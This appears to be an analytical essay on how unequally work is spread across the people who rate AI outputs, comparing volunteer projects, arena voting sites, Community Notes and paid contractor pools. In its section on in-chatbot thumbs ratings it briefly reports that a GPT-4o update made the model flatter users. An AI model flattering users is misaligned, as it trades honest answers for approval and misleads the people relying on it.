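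Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, allowed each customer's chance of leaving to change over time. They found that when this chance changed, it was more likely to have risen, even while the group's retention was improving. Better retention among long-standing raters would therefore be poor evidence of momentum, where each person becomes less likely to leave the longer they stay. Online projects may still have momentum, since paying for a subscription isn't much like volunteering.

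A cohort's retention curve therefore has the same weakness as a table of totals. Following a cohort helps if researchers also record what each person did. They can then check, as Panciera and colleagues did, whether the future core stood out on the first day. They can also check whether individuals became more active over time.

*Diversity of Online Community Activities* (Hogg and Szabo, 2008) provides evidence from an activity closer to rating. On Essembly, a political discussion site, people voted on controversial statements written by other users. The data covered 15,424 users and 1.3 million votes. Most users were active for less than a day, and the 4,762 who stayed longer cast most of the votes.

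Among those who stayed, the chance of leaving was roughly constant, at about 0.8% a day, but daily activity varied widely. Someone more active than 84% of this group did about 30 times as much per day as someone more active than only 16% of it. People's pace had almost no link to how long they stayed. If two people have the same daily chance of leaving, and one casts 30 votes a day while the other casts one, the first will on average end up with 30 times as many votes. Judging by totals alone, voting more would seem to have made people less likely to quit.

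The Essembly figures fit the idea of fixed differences between people well, but they are averages over each person's whole stay, so they can't show that the fast voters were fast from the beginning. They also do little to explain why most people left within a day.

Experience can change contributors even if their enthusiasm is fixed. *Countering underproduction of peer produced goods* (2025) followed individual Wikipedia contributors and found that those without accounts shifted towards articles whose quality lagged behind demand as they gained experience. Raters rarely choose their tasks, but long-serving ones might also come to judge answers differently from beginners, in which case the work would have partly shaped the core's tastes.

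### Gatekeeping

Early in the twentieth century, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even democratic parties and associations fall under the control of a few leaders as they grow. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested this "iron law of oligarchy" on 683 of Wikia's largest wikis, using data from every week of each wiki's history up to April 2010.

Larger communities were less likely to appoint new administrators. Each doubling in registered contributors was associated with about 14% lower odds that a wiki would appoint an administrator in a given week, holding constant its age, activity and existing number of administrators. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, kept attracting contributors until the study ended but appointed no administrators after late 2005.

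As the wikis grew, administrators also did more of the editing on the pages where communities discuss their rules, and they undid more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill looked at experienced contributors because their edits were unlikely to be vandalism. Doubling the number of contributors was associated with increases of only about 2% and 3%, or a fraction of an edit per week for a typical wiki.

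The study is good evidence that a small group holds on to authority, but much weaker evidence that this group does most of the work. On Wikipedia, administrators' share of edits shrank while they kept their special powers. Gatekeeping could still concentrate the work indirectly, since newcomers whose edits were reverted were less likely to stay. But cores formed on Zooniverse and Essembly without gatekeeping, so it isn't necessary for a core to form.

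### What would widen a rater pool?

Encouraging beginners should work much better if momentum is real than if people's differences are fixed. Suppose a developer persuades everyone in the 10,000-person example to make a second contribution and then leaves them alone. If momentum is real, the number who reach 100 contributions doubles from 100 to 200. If people's differences are fixed, it rises only to about 101, because two-thirds of the people who needed persuading stop again straight away. A developer could test this by prompting a random selection of new raters and comparing the shares of prompted and unprompted raters who were still rating months later.

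Even if momentum is real, encouragement would only slightly reduce the share of work done by the most active raters. In the example, the top 1%'s share would fall from 57% to 53%, because persuading more people to continue also produces more highly active raters. But the effective number of raters would rise from 48 to 86, so a developer who looked only at the top share might wrongly conclude that the effort had failed.

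Recruitment works under either explanation. Doubling the number of people who join the example pool doubles its effective number of raters to about 96 and leaves the top share unchanged. If differences are fixed, recruitment is also the main way to enlarge the core, because a developer can't make people keener. But people who are keen to rate AI answers may resemble one another. Recruiting more of them from the same place would raise the effective number without adding much variety of opinion, so a developer would do better to look for keen raters in places the current pool doesn't reach.

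Loosening the rules would help only where they are keeping people out. Raters who judge answers on their own have no power over one another, so veterans can't drive away newcomers as they can on a wiki. The company running the pool sets the entry requirements, and even a mild one can deter good contributions. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021) studied 136 wikis that began to make contributors log in. The change deterred a good deal of vandalism and other poor work, but most of the contributions it prevented were of higher quality. A rating site that dropped its login would probably get ratings from more people, but it would find it harder to tell whether 100 ratings came from 100 people or from one.

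## Do volunteers who rate AI follow the same pattern?

OpenAssistant and Aya offer the closest test of whether volunteers who rate AI follow Wikipedia's pattern. Both projects asked unpaid volunteers to make open training data for chatbots, and the volunteers knew what they were contributing to. Many more people judge AI in passing, by voting on a website that compares models or by clicking a thumbs-up in a chatbot. The two groups behave so differently that each needs a separate answer.

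### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant set out in January 2023 to create an open alternative to ChatGPT, and volunteers did all the work on its data. They wrote questions, wrote answers as the chatbot, scored one another's messages and ranked competing answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each.

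The volunteers supplied 461,292 quality ratings, which score single messages for qualities such as helpfulness and rudeness. The preference data came from the rankings, not from these ratings.

Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant part of the dataset, though they plot the distribution instead of giving the top contributors' share. They warn that the data probably give too much weight to these people's values and interests. They also couldn't rule out that some volunteers had used software to enter data, so a few of the busiest contributors may not have been working entirely by hand.

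Several volunteers ranked each set of answers, and the project's organisers merged their rankings into one, so no one person could decide the result alone. But a power user could still help rank far more sets of answers than anyone else.

OpenAssistant's organisers expected people to leave, so they split each conversation into single steps, such as writing one reply or ranking one set of answers. When a volunteer left, someone else could carry on from the same point. The project lost little more than that person's future work, whereas a departing Wikipedia editor may take years of knowledge about a subject with them.

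OpenAssistant volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, which puts the project partway between crowdsourcing and peer production by Benkler's test. Given this choice, so many people wanted to write opening questions that the organisers used a lottery to decide which conversations would continue. In the first release, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations (78%) consisted of a single question that had not yet been selected. A paid supplier could have assigned people to the less popular tasks.

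OpenAssistant tried to steer volunteers with points instead. Harder tasks earned more, and part of the reward depended on what other volunteers later thought of the work. Leaderboards showed the top scorers for the day, week, month and whole project. An all-time leaderboard mostly rewards people who are already very active, so it may have kept them working without doing much for newcomers.

The best-known figures on these volunteers come from a survey in which 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered it, about 2% of the total. The organisers advertised it on the project's Discord chat server, where active volunteers were more likely to see it, so it is weak evidence about the thousands who helped once or twice. But if active volunteers produced most of the data, a survey of them may describe the people behind the data better than a survey of everyone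 who signed up.

Of those who answered, over 95% were glad to have contributed to OpenAssistant, although about 41% found the tasks repetitive. About 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before, so the project had reached beyond the usual open-source enthusiasts.

Publicity also affected who joined the rater pool. Spanish became one of the two main languages in the dataset, alongside English, because prominent people in the Spanish machine-learning community had promoted the project.

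OpenAssistant closed after about ten months. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the end in a video from 24 October, which Willison (2023) summarises in *4th November 2023*. Kilcher called the project a success because other teams were using its data, but said that running the infrastructure and moderation teams took more effort than the organisers could justify. OpenAssistant's description of the final dataset gives 5 November as the last day of collection.

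It is harder to tell whether volunteers had already been leaving. The first release contained about 63,100 conversations that were either complete or waiting in the lottery. According to OpenAssistant, the final release has 64,592 opening questions in the same two categories, which is only slightly more. But the site was set not to ask for new questions in any language that already had a long queue, so volunteers may have been just as busy with other tasks.

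OpenAssistant's volunteer pool therefore disappeared without clearly following Wikipedia's pattern. Wikipedia lost newcomers while a foundation kept the site running, but OpenAssistant's organisers stopped supporting the project, which would have ended it however keen the volunteers were.

### Aya

Aya was a year-long project led by Cohere For AI, the AI company Cohere's research lab, to collect training data in languages that other datasets neglect. Volunteers wrote pairs of prompts and answers in languages they spoke fluently, edited other people's pairs and rated the results. Most of the published data comes from the writing and editing, so rating was only part of the volunteers' work.

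*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. About 68% were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. The users produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages.

Far fewer people did the work than registered. Singh and colleagues report an average of 24.75 contributors per language, or about 1,600 across all 65 languages. That total counts some people more than once because they contributed in several languages. At least 46% of registered users therefore have nothing in the final dataset, either because they never contributed or because the organisers excluded their contributions.

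Those who did take part were active on five days on average. They tended to be busiest just after joining and then do less, though a small group stayed active for long periods. People joined throughout the project, and late arrivals had little time to contribute, so the five-day average probably understates volunteers' commitment. Even so, only a small fraction stayed for the whole year. Aya's early attrition looks much like that of Wikipedia and Zooniverse.

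Its concentration is clearest within individual languages. The median language had 15 contributors. In 12 languages, the five most active people supplied every example, and in two of those, Zulu and Sindhi, one person supplied them all. Malagasy, by contrast, had both the most examples of any language, 14,597, and one of the most even distributions across contributors.

A figure for the whole dataset would hide how few people contribute in each language. If 65 people supplied the same number of examples, each person writing in a different language, the effective number of contributors would be 65 overall but only one in each language. A model trained on that dataset would learn Zulu from one person's examples. The same applies to preference data, where a large pool of raters may include only two or three people who can judge answers about tax law or organic chemistry.

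A keen volunteer can also repeat a mistake thousands of times. One Aya contributor submitted 3,684 examples in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding the format. The prompts were extracts of text with no question or instruction, and the answers continued the text. A casual visitor who made the same mistake would have affected a handful of examples.

Aya had a leaderboard too, which people could filter by language. A contributor earned two points for writing a new example and up to three for improving an existing one. These points rewarded quantity, so halfway through the project the organisers added a quality measure, the Aya Score, which averaged other contributors' ratings of a person's examples.

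After the organisers introduced the score, people submitted more work and wrote longer answers. Singh and colleagues credit the score, but there was no comparison group, so a recruitment drive or publicity could have caused the increases instead. The longer answers also don't prove that quality improved. The organisers had urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and contributors already tended to approve of longer examples, though the correlation was a modest 0.27.

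Small practical barriers kept some people out. At first, contributors had to sign in through Discord, which many people in some countries don't use or can't reach, so the organisers added Google accounts as an alternative. About 46% of users came to the site on mobile browsers. A project that assumed everyone had a desktop computer and a Discord account would have had a narrower pool, and the loss wouldn't have appeared in retention figures, which only count people who joined.

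### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) gives people a reason to visit other than helping research. A visitor types a question, gets free answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and then finds out which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 243,000 votes from 90,051 users between April 2023 and January 2024, an average of 2.7 votes per user.

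That average suggests a wide pool with no core of heavy voters, but a small group could still have cast most of the votes. Every user cast at least one vote, which leaves about 153,000 repeat votes. If the most active 1% of users had cast all of those, they would have supplied 63% of the data, a larger share than Wikipedia's most active editors contribute. The true share is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the average alone.

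Even in that extreme case, the pool would be broad by the standards of preference data. If the top 1% had divided the repeat votes equally, the effective number of raters would be about 2,200, compared with about 40 people on InstructGPT's whole labeling team. Starting with 90,000 people does a lot to protect a dataset against concentration.

The site also grew quickly, reaching 2,011,939 votes by 6 October 2024 (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*). That is about 6,800 votes a day since January, up from one or two thousand a day in the months before. Votes had jumped whenever the site added a model or updated its leaderboard, much as Zooniverse activity jumped when the press covered a project.

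The totals don't show whether the same voters came back for each new model or whether new voters, perhaps with different standards, replaced them. Zhao and colleagues note that no study had described the motives or behavior of the average voter on such a site. Chatbot Arena, one of the most widely used sources of human judgments about AI, is therefore one of the hardest to compare with Wikipedia.

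### A closer look at casual voters

3D Arena has published more about its voters. The site copies Chatbot Arena's format for AI systems that turn a picture into a three-dimensional object. Visitors log in, rotate two objects on screen and choose the one they prefer. Ebert (2025) reports in *3D Arena* that 8,096 people cast 123,243 votes between June 2024 and the end of May 2025. The median voter cast 8 votes and the average was 15.2.

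| Votes per person | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 61.6% |
| 11 to 50 | 34.7% |
| More than 50 | 3.7% |

The published figures fit Ebert's conclusion that the site has broad engagement and doesn't depend on a few "super voters", but they also fit a fairly strong core of frequent voters. About 300 people cast more than 50 votes each. Together they supplied at least 12% of the total, if each cast 51, and could have supplied as much as 66%, if everyone else voted as little as the figures allow. Knowing which is closer to the truth would require the share of votes cast by the most active voters.

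The spread of votes per person does differ from the pattern that small, repeated decisions to carry on would produce. Under the simple 1/n rule, 9% of people would cast more than ten votes and 2% would cast more than 50. On 3D Arena, 38% cast more than ten and 3.7% cast more than 50. Many more people passed ten votes than the rule predicts, but a much smaller fraction of them went on to pass 50. People typically seem to vote in one sitting and leave once they have seen enough, although Ebert doesn't report how many visits each person made.

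Broad participation doesn't guarantee careful judgment. Ebert compared two output formats of the same AI system, TRELLIS. One looked brighter because of how the site's software displayed it, and it scored 78 Elo points higher, which is equivalent to winning about 61% of direct contests. Professionals who make games or films generally need the other format, because they can edit and animate it. Thousands of casual voters can agree on a preference that has little to do with usefulness, and adding more voters won't correct it.

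### Thumbs inside chatbots

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in commercial chatbots may be the largest group of unpaid raters, but the companies rarely publish how many users do this, how often, or for how long.

Chatbot Arena, a site built to collect votes on AI models, offers a rough comparison. Chiang and colleagues estimated that it had over a million visitors by March 2024, and 90,051 people had voted by that January, so perhaps one visitor in eleven voted. Visitors could also chat with a single model without comparing anything, which partly explains why so few voted. The share is probably lower for ordinary chatbots, which nobody visits to give feedback.

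A popular chatbot can have many raters even if only a tiny share of its users give feedback. If 100 million people use it in a month and one in a thousand clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it has 100,000 raters. The company is unlikely to run out of raters, but it can't assume that they resemble its other users. People may click mainly when an answer delights or annoys them, and the ratings don't include the views of those who never click.

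An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made the model flatter users. This could have happened even if no small group had supplied most of the ratings, because a bias that many users share, such as a preference for agreeable answers, will persist in a pool of any size.

### Community Notes

Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, began as a way for volunteers to add context to misleading posts, not to rate AI. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

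The volunteers now spend much of their time judging AI-written text. In September 2025, X began to let developers submit notes written by AI. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, which X's parent company runs. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those the raters approved. The volunteers who rate notes have therefore become a rater pool too, although they judge each note separately.

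Most research covers the people who write notes, because X publishes detailed records of authorship and authors are easier to study. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.8 million notes written up to July 2025. The top 1% of authors had written 28% of them and the top 10% had written 58%, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68. The paper also gives the sum of the squared shares, which is equivalent to about 1,140 authors each writing the same number of notes.

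One account has a large effect on that last figure. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a single, apparently automated account wrote 33,186 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams and people impersonating digital-art projects. If it had a similar total in the data that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues used, leaving it out would raise the effective number of authors to roughly 1,800. Anyone measuring the concentration of a rater pool should first check whether its busiest members are people.

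Inequality among authors seems to have fallen as Community Notes expanded. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also calculated a separate Gini coefficient for each month. It was above 0.6 in 2021 and 2022, rose at first during the worldwide expansion, and then fell to about 0.5 from late 2023. These monthly figures aren't comparable with the 0.68, which covers the whole history. Over several years, an author who writes one note a month pulls far ahead of someone who wrote one note and quit, but the two count equally in the month when both wrote one.

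Community Notes partly contradicts the idea that a core group does a growing share of the work as a project ages. Opening the programme to more countries brought in enough new authors to spread the work more evenly within each month. By late 2024, users everywhere were eligible, so the company could broaden participation further only by attracting or keeping more of them.

### Do note writers stay?

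New Community Notes authors have become less likely to keep writing. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports the share of authors still writing a year after their first note, grouped by the half-year in which they started. The share fell from 46% for those who started in the first half of 2023 to 40% for the next group, then to 34% and 31% for the two groups that started in 2024.

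This resembles Wikipedia around its peak, when the number of active editors was still rising but each new cohort did worse than the last. The number of people writing at least one note a month levelled off at around 40,000 in the second half of 2024. In the simple model of a settling community, a community with worse retention ends up smaller unless more people join.

Individual authors are still much more persistent than most online volunteers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues examined 134,525 first-time authors since January 2024 and found that 72% wrote at least one more note. Under the 1/n rule, only half would have done so. The entry requirements probably explain much of the difference. New members of Community Notes must earn the right to write notes by rating other people's, so most people with only a passing interest leave before they become authors.

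Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also ran a test that bears on whether attention keeps people contributing. X's software scores each note for helpfulness and generally publishes those that reach 0.4. First-time authors whose notes just reach that score should be much like those whose notes just miss it, so comparing them is closer to an experiment than the studies of Digg and YouTube were.

Authors whose first note appeared in public were 9.6 percentage points more likely to write another. But the margin of error ran from 3.3 points less likely to 23.5 points more likely, so the test couldn't establish that publication helped. When a fault briefly hid all notes from X in May 2025, the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level, which is another hint that publication matters. Many carried on, perhaps because they didn't know about the fault.

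The researchers worry that note writers will become discouraged because X publishes only about a tenth of notes, and that share has been falling. They may be right, but their own test offers little support.

AI may also discourage people from writing notes. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human work, pointing out that 42% of posts with an approved note had no note from a human. But the same would be true if people had seen the AI's note and decided not to write their own. When the Community Writer and someone else both wrote notes on the same post, the AI was first 60% of the time. The daily number of approved notes rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, but Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that human contributions to published notes remained far below their earlier peaks. Neither trend shows how many notes people would have written without the AI.

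### The people who rate the notes

There are many more raters than writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 605,000 people had written or rated at least one note in the past month, about fifteen times the number who had written one. By June 2026, 1,408,000 people had taken part, so at least 43% of all contributors were active in a single month. On English Wikipedia, fewer than 2% of the registered users who had ever edited were active in a 30-day period.

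The comparison favors Community Notes, because it is twenty years younger and a contributor counts as active after one rating. X also sends contributors notifications to rate particular notes. Still, a difference this large suggests that a small task, shown to people on a site they already use, can retain volunteers much better than editing an encyclopedia can.

The crowd is also still growing. The total number of people who had taken part rose by 350,000 during 2025 and by another 128,000 by June 2026. This growth fits poorly with the prediction that a pool shrinks because newcomers stop replacing those who leave, though the figures count people, not ratings.

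The second prediction fits the evidence better. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* finds that a small group of contributors supplies a disproportionate share of both the ratings and the notes. The pool is large and fairly loyal, but its work is divided very unequally. X requires a note to have support from people who usually disagree, which offers some protection because a core with uniform views can't publish a note by itself.

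Even so, there are too few raters for the work. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X can publish it, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still awaiting a decision had fewer than ten. An AI system can produce notes far faster than people can read them, so raters may fall behind even if their number doesn't fall.

X has responded by rationing raters' attention. The Community Writer tries to predict which posts are likely to end up with an approved note, and skips many of the others. Once a note has a few ratings, sometimes only three, the system withdraws it if approval looks unlikely. As a result, the Community Writer accounted for 41% of proposed notes but used only 22% of all ratings. About 29% of the ratings its notes received went to notes that were eventually approved, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers.

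Unlike Wikipedia's automated reverts, this automation withdraws an AI's work, so it is less likely to drive newcomers away. Miller and colleagues suggest that raters may even stay longer if more of the notes they support are shown publicly. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and the evidence from first-time authors is a reason for caution.

### What separates a project from a casual vote?

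Volunteers for OpenAssistant and Aya had to read the guidelines, understand what made a good answer and sometimes research a subject before replying. People will do that for a cause, for the company of other volunteers or for a place on a leaderboard, but most won't do it for long. The few who persist become valuable and hard to replace. Volunteer communities such as Wikipedia are a good precedent for these projects, at least in how many people leave early and how much of the work a few contributors do.

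People visit Chatbot Arena to try new models for free, and voting is a by-product that takes a few seconds. Most of them may never return, but that hardly matters as long as others arrive.

Casual pools have a different weakness, their dependence on traffic. If people found a better place to try new models, they would stop visiting and voting, however well the site's owners welcomed newcomers. What happened to Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release is a better guide to that danger than Wikipedia's slow decline. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues mention an early sign of something similar on X, where other researchers found that engagement with Community Notes fell after the company introduced Grok, a chatbot that also checks facts on request.

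The number of 3D Arena voters drops steeply after 50 votes, so the effort a task takes doesn't fully explain how much the most active volunteers contribute. Wilkinson's findings suggested that quick tasks lead a small core of people to contribute far more than everyone else, which would have given 3D Arena an unusually large number of very heavy voters. An easy task may make it possible to contribute thousands of times, but people have few reasons to return to a site with no community and no reward for voting.

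Community Notes falls between the two kinds. Rating a note takes little effort, and X shows the task to people already using the site, so many take part. But contributors also have to sign up and build a record before they can write notes, which gives some of them a stake in the project. A developer who wants a broad pool of unpaid raters could learn more from this arrangement than from OpenAssistant's, if it already has a popular product to attach the task to.

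The difference matters most when people leave. If Chatbot Arena's ten busiest voters had quit in January 2024, the other 90,000 could have kept voting. But losing only two people would have left Aya with no examples in Zulu or Sindhi.

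## How concentrated are paid rater pools, and how did they become so?

The few developers that have disclosed who rated for them relied on small groups. A paid pool could be very broad, because a company can hire as many raters as it can afford.

WebGPT was an OpenAI model that searched the web and answered questions with references. Its human data came from 56 contractors, and the five most active produced about half of it (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). Ten of the contractors came through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 46 through Surge AI, a company that provides data workers. The full dataset included about 21,500 comparisons and 6,200 demonstrations, in which a contractor searched the web and wrote an answer for the model to imitate.

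Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the preference data Anthropic collected to train an AI assistant, according to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic also paid some 300 workers to try to provoke harmful answers from chatbots, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attempts. OpenAI did not publish how InstructGPT's contractors divided their work.

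| Dataset | People | Share of the most active | Highest possible effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56 | 5 people, about 50% | 18 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | Not given | About 20 people, about 80% | 31 |
| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harm | About 300 | About 50 people, about 80% | 77 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Not given | 40 |

The last column assumes that work was divided equally among the most active people and equally among everyone else. Any inequality within either group would lower the figure. For WebGPT, it could be as low as 5.

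Work is spread no more unequally in paid rater pools than in volunteer projects. The top 9% of WebGPT's contractors did half of the work, and the top sixth of the workers who tried to provoke harmful output did 80% of it. On Zooniverse, the top 10% of volunteers did nearly 80%. But Zooniverse's top 10% were about 10,000 people across seven projects, while WebGPT's top 10% were five or six people.

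These figures all date from 2021 and 2022, and comparable ones for the leading laboratories' current models are hard to find. Coyne notes that the reasons for choosing particular raters, instructions and checks are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated" in technical reports. Today's pools may be much larger or just as narrow.

A research dataset from 2025 shows that paid work needn't be so concentrated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the median rater completed 26 conversations, containing 67 comparisons, and the most active completed 249. Since half of the 3,603 raters completed at least 26 conversations each, the pool completed more than 46,000 in total, so no one supplied more than about 0.5% of them. The same figures imply an effective number of raters of at least 640. However, the researchers wanted to capture differences of opinion, so their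 pool is a poor guide to what companies do when they only want a better chatbot.

### How Anthropic chose its raters

Bai and colleagues describe their procedure in unusual detail.

1. They invited American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to people with a consistently good record. They had also tried the general and international workforce, but spot checks suggested that its work was considerably worse.

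2. Instead of assessing everyone, they picked out the roughly 20 people who had done most of the work and read their conversations. They looked mainly for sophisticated and varied writing, on the theory that people who wrote well would also be good at choosing between answers.

3. They put the workers who passed on a "select" list and kept working with them throughout the project. They invited these workers to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, where workers could report faults and complain if the pay was too low for a slow task.

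4. They hired more people through Upwork after similarly light checks. The select group eventually had about 30 members, half from each platform.

The select group regularly received the high-priority tasks. Other Mechanical Turk workers got work less often, and it mostly involved provoking harmful answers.

Before the researchers selected anyone, a few people in the larger group they had invited were already choosing to do most of the tasks, much as a few volunteers do on Wikipedia. The researchers then made this imbalance permanent by considering only the busiest people for the select group. A thoughtful rater with time for only five conversations a week would probably not have been selected.

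Bai and colleagues expected diverse data to be very valuable and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, so they let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. But a crowd of 30 can provide only limited variety. Anthropic's workers also wrote the questions, so the same small group influenced both what the model learned to discuss and which answers it learned to prefer. InstructGPT's raters, by contrast, mostly judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI used no more than 200 prompts from any one customer.

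Anthropic chose crowdworkers who wrote well, but they often judged answers differently from its researchers. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For WebGPT the agreement rate was 74%, though the Anthropic and WebGPT teams may have treated ties differently.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead tested candidates' judgment before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to difficult prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI generally looked for people who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of the flags and rankings.

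The InstructGPT results show little sign that such a test fills a pool with people who think alike. Raters whom OpenAI hired without the test agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time) than those who had passed it (73%). But a test that rewards agreement with the researchers could still shift the pool's opinions towards theirs.

### Why a few people were enough

A WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the whole dataset took roughly 5,100 hours of work, or two and a half years for one full-time employee. If the top five contractors' share of the hours matched their share of the data, they each worked about 500 hours, and the other 51 contractors averaged about 50.

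Anthropic's needs were modest too. In the final phase of its project, it collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks, retraining its models roughly every week on the new ones. A conversation typically yielded four comparisons, so 30 people could have supplied them all by each having about 37 conversations a week.

Using more people would also have cost more. Each WebGPT contractor received a video and detailed written instructions, then completed a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater complete the same ones, about 17 hours of work per rater at 10 minutes each. Someone who leaves after a week costs almost as much to train and check as someone who stays for months, so a manager has a good reason to offer more work to current raters.

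Piece rates probably add to the imbalance by rewarding speed. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers by the task and its Upwork workers by the hour. The select group had similar numbers of each, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of its weekly comparisons, or about four to six times as many per person. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the pay structure, which encouraged quicker conversations, and to Mechanical Turk workers choosing to do more of them.

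The comparison exaggerates the effect of piece rates because the team had picked those Mechanical Turk workers from among the most prolific. Pools can also become concentrated without piece rates. OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour, and five of them still produced half of the data.

Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from people on hourly pay, but people on piece rates produced data much faster. If a developer mixes the two groups, the faster group has more influence on the reward model, whether or not its judgment is better.

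### Narrow from the start

A pool may have only 30 regular raters because it shrank or because researchers chose a small group. Wikipedia admitted almost anyone and then lost most of them, so a small group of regulars there would reasonably suggest a decline. Anthropic's select group was small because the researchers chose a small group, so its size doesn't show whether people were leaving.

To tell whether a paid pool had eroded, a researcher would need its effective number of raters for each month and a record of who was offered work and declined it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed totals or snapshots, which support the prediction that a small core does most of the rating but can't test the prediction that the pool shrinks.

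Nakano and colleagues surveyed only contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks, to exclude people who dropped out during or soon after the trial. Some paid raters evidently left early, as most volunteers do, but Nakano and colleagues don't say how many.

### How many people could a developer reach?

Anthropic found its most prolific raters on Mechanical Turk, where Amazon advertised 500,000 registered workers. That figure includes many who no longer take part, so researchers borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how many were active. The Psychonomic Society's *Catching the same fish twice* gives the example of someone who catches 50 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. The next day, a quarter of the catch has tags. If a quarter of all the fish in the lake are tagged too, the lake contains 200 fish.

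Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, applied the method to psychology experiments. They pooled records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015. Workers' identification numbers served as tags. The researchers treated each three-month period as a separate sample and used a version of the method that allows for people joining and leaving.

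"The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers" (Stewart et al., 2015) estimates that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three-month period, and that the seven laboratories studied could together reach about 11,800. About 26% of a laboratory's workers left and were replaced each quarter, so half were gone after about seven months.

Higher pay did not bring in more people. The estimated pool was 8,400 for the quarter of tasks with the lowest hourly pay and 6,200 for the quarter with the highest. Larger batches of tasks did reach more people, with the estimate rising from 3,400 for the smallest to 11,400 for the largest. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the most active workers watch for new tasks and take them before others can. A small, well-paid batch would then go mostly to regulars. This explanation is plausible, but the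 laboratories also differed in other ways, and no experiment isolated the cause.

### Why a later estimate was so much larger

Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) reached a far higher figure in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. They posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and paid five cents per response. Only one person could answer each posting, and nobody could answer more than once in 30 days. The survey drew 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

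Difallah and colleagues first assumed that all workers were equally likely to answer. This gave a pool of about 12,000, close to the combined figure for Stewart's seven laboratories. But far too many people had answered only once, and too many had answered almost every month, for the assumption to hold.

Such differences make the fish method give too low an answer. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers. In any month, 100 keen workers each have a 90% chance of answering a survey, and the other 900 each have a 10% chance. The survey catches about 180 people a month, half of them keen. Of the 180 caught in the first month, about 81 keen workers and 9 others answer again in the second. The method then puts the total at

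180 × 180 / 90 = 360,

although the true total is 1,000. The keen workers turn up so reliably that the researcher seems to have caught nearly everyone.

In general, if M is the average chance of taking part and V is the variance of that chance across workers,

estimated number = true number / (1 + V / M²).

Difallah and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each worker had a different chance of answering the survey. Under the best-fitting version, 78% of workers never appeared in the survey, so the 39,461 who did were only 22% of a total of about 178,800 over the whole period. Another method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the chances vary, gave a minimum of about 97,600.

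Stewart and colleagues had also worried about very active workers, so they repeated their analysis without anyone who appeared in at least 10 of the 13 quarters. The combined estimate rose only from 11,800 to 12,400. Difallah and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining workers still differ widely. Their objection is strong when applied to estimates of how many people used the platform. But Stewart and colleagues were estimating how many workers a laboratory could reach with its own tasks and entry requirements, and that number would be smaller even without any statistical error.

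The smaller figure is also more useful for judging how varied a rater pool will be, because it is close to the effective number of contributors. The fish method ignores differences between workers, and the formula for the resulting error also converts a head count into an effective number. In the example, the 1,000 workers answer surveys in such unequal amounts that they are equivalent to 360 equally active people, which is also the fish method's estimate.

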